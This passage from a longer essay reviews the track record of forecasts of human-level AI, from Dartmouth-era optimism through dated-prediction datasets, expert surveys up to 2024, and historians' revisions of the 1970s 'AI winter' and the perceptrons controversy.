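When Armstrong posted the case study on a forum as *AI prediction case study 1*, one reader argued that the proposal resembled an estimate for an industrial project more than a prediction, because it stated a scope, a number of people and a schedule. Planners of such projects often adjust their estimates to fit the deadline and the budget. Another reader concluded that early progress in a field is a poor baseline for estimating its final success.

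| Cases to compare with | What usually happened | Forecast for artificial intelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Problems the proposers had already modelled | They solved them | Early success |
| Parts of artificial intelligence up to 1965 | Quick success, then a slowdown | Disappointment |
| Ambitious projects with a fixed deadline | They overran | Late, by an unknown amount |

The outside view includes no rule for choosing which row to use. Little of the evidence in the second row existed in 1955, so Dreyfus had ten years of results that were not available to the Dartmouth group. His better record up to 2014 therefore does not show that he reasoned better than they did.

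Armstrong and colleagues still call Dreyfus's criticisms "astoundingly prescient". They think he was often right for the right reasons, for example about the trouble computers would have with ambiguity, but that he pushed his conclusions to extremes. In their view, people in 1965 had good grounds to find him implausible, since he was an outsider contradicting real experts, but the experts should at least have accepted that he might be right and watched for further cycles of success and stalling.

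### Ninety-five dated forecasts

Because two famous cases cannot show how good forecasts of artificial intelligence usually are, Armstrong and colleagues used a collection of 257 predictions from 1950 to 2012, 95 of which give a date for human-level AI. Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter had assembled the collection for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation in California.

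They had theoretical reasons to expect these forecasts to be poor. The psychologist James Shanteau had found that experts judge well when they do the same task repeatedly, receive feedback and can break the problem into parts. Someone who forecasts human-level AI may wait decades for a single result, whereas weather forecasters learn the next day whether it rained.

The predicted dates fit this expectation. With forecasts beyond 2100 excluded, they had a standard deviation of 26 years and showed no sign of converging. More than a third placed human-level AI 15 to 25 years after the forecast was made. Forecasts that had already failed showed the same tendency.

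Armstrong and Sotala's *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012) had also reported from these data that experts' forecasts were indistinguishable from those of non-experts, and the 2014 paper repeated this. In *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, Grace (2016) showed that the finding came from a spreadsheet error. The data had no column for whether the forecaster was an expert, and Armstrong and Sotala had instead used a column for whether the forecast rested on unexplained expert authority. As a result, I. J. Good, Hans Moravec, Ray Kurzweil and others were counted as both experts and non-experts. Sotala (2016) accepted the correction and pointed out that Grace could find the error because he and Armstrong had published their data.

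Armstrong then recounted the forecasts from 2000 onwards by group. "AGI researchers" are people who work specifically on artificial general intelligence:

| Forecasters | Placed AI 10 to 25 years ahead | Placed it more than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |

Each group is small, and Armstrong called the data "incredibly sparse", but people who had chosen to work on general intelligence seem to have expected it soonest. They may have known more, or optimists may be more likely to choose that work.

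A separate criticism concerns the comparison with failed forecasts. Armstrong and Sotala inferred from the resemblance between failed forecasts and the whole collection that recent ones were probably just as flawed. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* rejects this inference because short forecasts fail first. Suppose that thirty people make a forecast in each of 1980, 1990 and 2000, with ten of them choosing each horizon, and that human-level AI has not arrived by 2005:

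| Year of forecast | 10 years ahead | 20 years ahead | 30 years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1980 | failed | failed | still open |
| 1990 | failed | still open | still open |
| 2000 | still open | still open | still open |

The 30 failed forecasts have an average horizon of 13 years, compared with 20 for all 90. Failed forecasts therefore have shorter horizons than the rest even if people's forecasting habits never change. Armstrong and Sotala found that the two sets look alike, so those habits have probably changed.

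AI Impacts, a project that Grace helped to found, also compared early and late forecasts. Forecasts from before and after 2000 had similar horizons, but all six from before 1980 had horizons shorter than the collection's median of 30 years. If each had an even chance of being shorter, all six would be shorter only one time in 64 (½⁶). The early forecasters who published dates seem to have been unusually optimistic.

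Critics often joke that human-level AI is always twenty years away. Such a constant gap is suspicious because it suggests that forecasters are not learning from events, but AI Impacts notes that it does not prove they are reasoning badly. In both 1960 and 1980, someone could consistently give even odds of success within about twenty years if she thought each year had a 3.4 per cent chance of success, provided nobody had succeeded yet, because 0.966²⁰ is about 0.5.

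All of these results rest on a narrow sample. In a review for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organisation, Muehlhauser (2016) examined 65 forecasts from an edited version of the collection. He found that 46 came from three groups: the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit circle of 1990s futurists, and people one blogger interviewed in 2011 and 2012. By 2018 AI Impacts knew of around 1,300 public predictions of human-level AI, according to *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022).

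Forecasts based on a measured trend did better in at least one case. In 1999 Kurzweil published a long list of predictions for 2009, mostly by projecting the growth of computing power. Armstrong and colleagues split the list into 172 statements for nine volunteers to judge. In 42 per cent of their 531 assessments, the volunteers rated a statement true or weakly true, which Armstrong and colleagues considered impressive for such specific claims. A review that Kurzweil commissioned gave him 102 out of 108. Armstrong and colleagues concluded that his model deserved more trust than his judgement. Simon had no comparable trend to project in 1957, only a few programs on different tasks.

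### How many people shared the optimism

Muehlhauser found that the vast majority of early papers on artificial intelligence do not discuss how fast the field would approach human-level machines. Researchers who expected slow progress may have had less reason to publish a forecast. Muehlhauser also checked the original sources of the famous forecasts and concluded that enthusiasm about AI peaked between 1956 and 1973, but that later writers often exaggerate it.

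His clearest example is a 1970 article in *Life* magazine, in which Brad Darrach quoted Minsky as expecting a machine with the general intelligence of an average person in three to eight years. The quotation is poor evidence of what Minsky believed, because he denied having said it and wrote a long rebuttal, and because the article contains factual errors. It calls Alan Turing "Ronald" and credits the Stanford robot Shakey with abilities far beyond those of the real machine, which could barely get down a straight corridor.

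Muehlhauser is less convincing when he tries to soften Simon's best-known forecast. He dates the forecast, that machines would be able to do any work a man can do within twenty years, to 1960. He doubts that Simon meant machines as capable as people, because in the same passage Simon expected people to keep a comparative advantage in jobs such as handling rough and changeable surroundings.

But comparative advantage does not require people to be better at anything. If a machine can process 100 invoices or make two repairs in an hour, and a person can process ten invoices or make one repair, the machine is better at both. But in the time each takes to make one repair, the machine could process 50 invoices and the person only ten, so a firm with few machines should leave repairs to people. Simon could therefore expect machines to be able to do every job and people to keep some of them, without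 contradicting himself.

Another passage from 1960 supports the stronger reading. In *There Was No 'First AI Winter'* (Communications of the ACM, 2023), the historian Thomas Haigh quotes Simon as expecting that within "much less than 25 years" machines would be technically able to replace people in every function of an organisation.

Other well-informed people made forecasts that were just as bold, and some later pushed their dates back. I. J. Good, a mathematician who had worked with Turing on wartime codes, guessed in 1959 that a really useful artificial brain would take about 20 years, with a range of 13 to 30. In 1962 he guessed that a machine able to set off an explosive development in science would arrive in 1978. By 1970 he expected an "ultraintelligent" machine in about 1994, give or take ten years, which was 16 years later than the date he had given eight years earlier. He had at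 least given a range and said he thought success was more likely than not.

The doubters included people who knew the subject well. Muehlhauser reprints part of a 1961 panel discussion in which McCarthy told John Pierce of Bell Laboratories that his picture of computers was static and almost completely false. Minsky doubted that an IBM 704 with more memory could be as intelligent as a person in fairly broad areas, but he still thought it possible. He offered to bet that the 704 could eventually read handwriting faster than people. Pierce, who later chaired the ALPAC committee on machine translation, asked how long he would have to wait and whether he would live that long.

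Claude Shannon explained his doubts in the same discussion. He said that a computer can imitate any process that someone has described exactly, but nobody could describe the brain that way, and the imitation might be very slow. Simulations of thought had so far achieved only "qualified success". He suspected that recognising patterns and translating languages might need a different type of computer, in which the work is spread over many components and no single one has a simple job, and he thought that designing one would take very deep insight.

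Shannon's description fits modern neural networks, which spread their knowledge over billions of weights, although they run as programs on digital chips. In 1963 he wrote that machines smarter than people were a long way off, if they ever came. Shannon was one of four people who wrote the Dartmouth proposal, and within eight years of signing it he had publicly placed its most ambitious goal far in the future, without relying on Dreyfus's arguments or the failures of the 1970s.

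Muehlhauser tried to imagine what he would have concluded himself. With fewer than 15 hours of study, mostly spent talking to optimists such as Simon and Minsky, he thinks he might well have believed them. With more than 40 hours, he would probably have come closer to the views of Shannon and Pierce. He also expects he would have found Dreyfus persuasive, whereas Armstrong and colleagues thought people had good reason not to. They differ because Muehlhauser imagines checking Dreyfus's arguments, while Armstrong and colleagues ask whether Dreyfus's credentials justified trusting him.

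Muehlhauser admits that he cannot read the 1965 report as if he did not know what happened next. He also notes that people in the 1950s had less reason to distrust experts. Governments took long-range forecasting seriously, and most of the research showing how poorly experts do it came decades later. Even that research has gaps, and Muehlhauser (2019) found in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* that many old long-range forecasts are too vague to score.

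### Surveys in 1972 and 2024

A survey avoids some of these problems because it includes people who would never have published a forecast. The earliest known survey on human-level AI dates from 1972, when Donald Michie asked 67 British and American computer scientists (63 by AI Impacts' count) when computers would show adult human-level intelligence. According to Muehlhauser, 27 per cent said twenty years or less, 32 per cent said twenty to fifty years, and 42 per cent said more than fifty.

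The scientists who expected general intelligence by 1992 were wrong, but they were a minority. Most scientists in or near the field did not share Simon's expectations, at least by 1972. The 1972 survey cannot show what they had thought in 1957, because the report on machine translation and the failure of several dated forecasts may have changed their views. The next survey that Muehlhauser knows of was in 2005.

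AI Impacts has since surveyed AI researchers four times. It asks when there will be an even chance that machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) gives the combined answers:

| Survey | Even chance by | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 45 |
| 2022 | 2059 | 37 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 24 |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 18 |

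Over eight years of surveys, the date these researchers expect has moved 19 years closer, whereas Good postponed his. They also expect human-level machines much sooner than Michie's respondents, whose median was about fifty years, even though they use a more demanding definition.

The answers depend heavily on the wording. When AI Impacts asked in 2024 about the automation of every occupation, the date was 2098, which was 56 years later than for a differently worded question, and the surveyors could not fully explain the gap. They contacted 19,874 addresses and analysed 1,580 replies. People at the leading AI companies were probably under-represented, since those companies publish less than they used to. The 2023 survey was larger, with 2,778 respondents (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*). A larger sample does not remove the effect of wording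 or the risk that optimists are more likely to enter the field. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists both among the weaknesses of such surveys.

Researchers can already check some nearer forecasts. Levermore (2023) compared the milestones in the 2016 survey with what had happened. He judged that progress in writing text and code had been faster than the experts expected, and progress in games and robotics slower. Overall, he thought the experts had done slightly better than chance at ranking which areas would advance fastest. Forecasts one year ahead have been more accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that the median forecast was mostly accurate on five tests related to AI research, which have exact scores and short deadlines.

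Experts disagreed widely about the chance of a major mathematical breakthrough until shortly before one came. In a 2025 survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, a quarter of the experts gave AI an 81 per cent chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem by 2040, and another quarter gave it only 30 per cent. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of these problems, came in November 2026. One event cannot show which group had judged the odds better, though it does show that the experts of 2025 could be too cautious about a problem as well as too bold.

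### The history as participants tell it

Most readers know the early history of artificial intelligence from participants or from writers who interviewed them. Pamela McCorduck recorded long interviews with the founders for *Machines Who Think* (1979). Daniel Crevier interviewed many researchers for his 1993 history. Nils Nilsson, who wrote *The Quest for Artificial Intelligence* (2009), had worked in the field since the early 1960s. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig rely mainly on published work for the summary in their standard textbook.

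Historians broadly agree that the founders had striking early successes, expected too much, ran into larger problems, and learned to be careful. Russell and Norvig call the years from 1952 to 1969 a time of "early enthusiasm, great expectations" and those from 1966 to 1973 "a dose of reality". Crevier writes that older researchers gradually realised in the 1970s how over-optimistic their schedule had been. On this account, the founders honestly misjudged the difficulty. McCarthy said in 2006 that the Dartmouth workshop had fallen short of his expectations because artificial intelligence was harder than they had thought.

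Interviews can preserve what nobody wrote down at the time, but they are prone to the kind of misremembering that Armstrong and colleagues warn about. Minsky later recalled that around 1970 he had agreed with McCarthy's estimate of "four to four hundred years". Muehlhauser could find no version of McCarthy's remark from before 1977. Moravec, a former student of McCarthy's, wrote that McCarthy started his Stanford project in 1963 aiming to build a fully intelligent machine in a decade. Both men may have adopted the cautious range later and misremembered when they first held it.

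These histories also disagree about when the mood changed. Russell and Norvig start the period they call "a dose of reality" in 1966. The computer designer Danny Hillis told McCorduck that MIT's laboratory was in "explosive growth" in 1974, but that the problems looked harder a few years later. Nilsson describes the decade from about 1975 to 1985 as a boom, especially for expert systems, programs that apply a specialist's rules to a narrow subject. By 1986, one such program was saving the computer maker DEC an estimated $40 million a year.

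### What the choice of tasks did to the field

Feigenbaum and McCorduck wrote in 1983 that the young scientists of the 1950s and 1960s believed that whoever understood great chess playing would understand the core of human intelligence. The historian Nathan Ensmenger examines the consequences of this belief in *Is Chess the Drosophila of Artificial Intelligence?* (2012). Researchers had compared chess to the fruit fly *Drosophila*, which is cheap and breeds quickly, so geneticists study it to learn about heredity in general.

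Ensmenger argues from the published record of computer chess and from histories of genetics that choosing a convenient research subject changes the science. Chess had clear rules, ratings and tournaments, so programmers concentrated on winning games. They won by searching deeper on faster machines, which taught researchers little about how people think. McCarthy, who liked to compare chess in AI to fruit flies in genetics, later complained that computer chess had developed as genetics might have if geneticists had spent their time breeding fruit flies for racing.

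Chess programs improved steadily, as the early forecasters had hoped. But Ensmenger's work suggests that the forecasters, besides getting the dates wrong, overestimated how much of intelligence this improvement measured. That helps explain how Simon's chess forecast could come true in 1997 without his other expectations being met.

In *Of Models and Machines* (2015), Stephanie Dick similarly concludes that the Logic Theorist, Newell, Shaw and Simon's theorem-proving program, reflected the limits of RAND's JOHNNIAC computer as well as their theory of the mind. To fit their model of human problem solving into the computer, they had to invent ways of storing and retrieving symbols that had no counterpart in how people do logic on paper. If she is right, the program's 38 proofs were weaker evidence about human reasoning than Simon assumed when he cited the program in 1957. The proofs were still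 correct, so her argument does not reduce what the program achieved in logic.

Ronald Kline's *The Cybernetics Moment* (2015) covers the fashion for information theory, drawing on the letters and papers of Wiener, Shannon, McCulloch and others. Kline describes an argument among researchers about how widely the theory applied. British researchers tended to use "information theory" to mean a broad science of information that included meaning, while many American engineers wanted to reserve the term for Shannon's mathematics. Shannon's 1956 warning was part of this dispute. Two years later, his MIT colleague Peter Elias published an editorial mocking papers with titles like "Information Theory, Photosynthesis, and Religion".

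Kline's evidence helps in judging whether the expectations were unreasonable at the time. Shannon had warned about the limits of information theory, so people who overlooked them afterward had less excuse than those who overestimated the Logic Theorist, whose weaknesses became clear only with Wang's program.

### Whether the field collapsed in the 1970s

In the usual story, disappointment led to a first "AI winter" between about 1974 and 1980, when money and confidence disappeared. Researchers only began to use the phrase in 1984, when Drew McDermott and others warned that inflated hopes for expert systems could end in disaster. Haigh argues that the 1970s winter never happened. He looked for figures on the whole research community instead of a few famous laboratories, and found that:

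- SIGART, the artificial intelligence group of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), had 1,241 members in 1973, about twice as many as in 1969.
- By mid-1978 it had 3,500, or one in every eleven ACM members. The ACM as a whole had grown by less than half since 1969.
- The term "artificial intelligence" became steadily more common in books through the 1970s. Its growth had stalled in the mid-1960s, supposedly a golden age.

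Society membership is a good measure of interest but a poor one of funding or optimism. A student could join SIGART without believing that human-level machines were near. Haigh calls his figures only a first step and accepts that the leading American laboratories may have suffered, since Congress restricted military funding of basic research in these years. The British loss of confidence after Lighthill's report is also compatible with growth elsewhere. Haigh's evidence contradicts the claim that the field shrank, but not Crevier's claim that its members lowered their expectations. In lecture slides, Haigh himself describes a turn in the 1970s towards the difficulties of representing knowledge, partly in response to critics such as Dreyfus.

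He places the real winter later. In his next column for Communications of the ACM, he describes a government-funded bubble in expert systems during the 1980s, followed by a two-decade slump. Muehlhauser thinks the excitement in the 1980s was mostly about useful programs for narrow purposes. If so, the most damaging collapse followed promises that had little to do with general intelligence.

Haigh judges the early forecasters more harshly than Armstrong and colleagues do. He points out that computers had always been sold on futuristic promises, but that progress in graphics, databases and computer communication eventually exceeded the optimistic forecasts of the time. The methods of the early AI researchers did not deliver what Simon had promised. Haigh also notes that a handful of laboratories depended on a few rich sponsors, mostly military, and had to persuade them that spectacular success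 was close. This is a reason to discount public forecasts, although it does not show that Simon or Minsky privately believed anything different. Simon and Minsky made some of their boldest statements to colleagues and managers, not to sponsors.

Jon Agar's *What Is Science For?* (2020) shows that the Science Research Council gave Lighthill some direction at the start, so his report was less independent than it appeared. Haigh goes further and writes that the council commissioned it to justify withdrawing money from Michie's laboratory in Edinburgh. Agar also finds that Lighthill believed throughout his career that the best research stays close to practical problems. His dislike of general-purpose robots therefore came partly from his view of science and not only from their results. His argument about the combinatorial explosion has to be judged on its merits, but his conclusion is weaker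 evidence of what an impartial expert would have thought.

Mikel Olazaran interviewed researchers from both sides for *A Sociological Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy* (1996) and found that much of the shift away from neural networks came before another supposed turning point, Minsky and Papert's publication of their proofs in 1969. By the mid-1960s, several groups had run into the problem of training more than one layer and had moved to other work, while money and talent were going to programs that manipulated symbols. According to Russell and Norvig, funding for neural networks soon dwindled to almost nothing after the proofs were published.

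He argues that researchers only later came to treat the book as proof that neural networks in general were a dead end, although its theorems covered a restricted class of them. A few people, including Stephen Grossberg in the United States and Teuvo Kohonen in Finland, kept studying networks through the 1970s. Most researchers had stopped trying, so the small amount of work from that decade was weak evidence about what neural networks could do.
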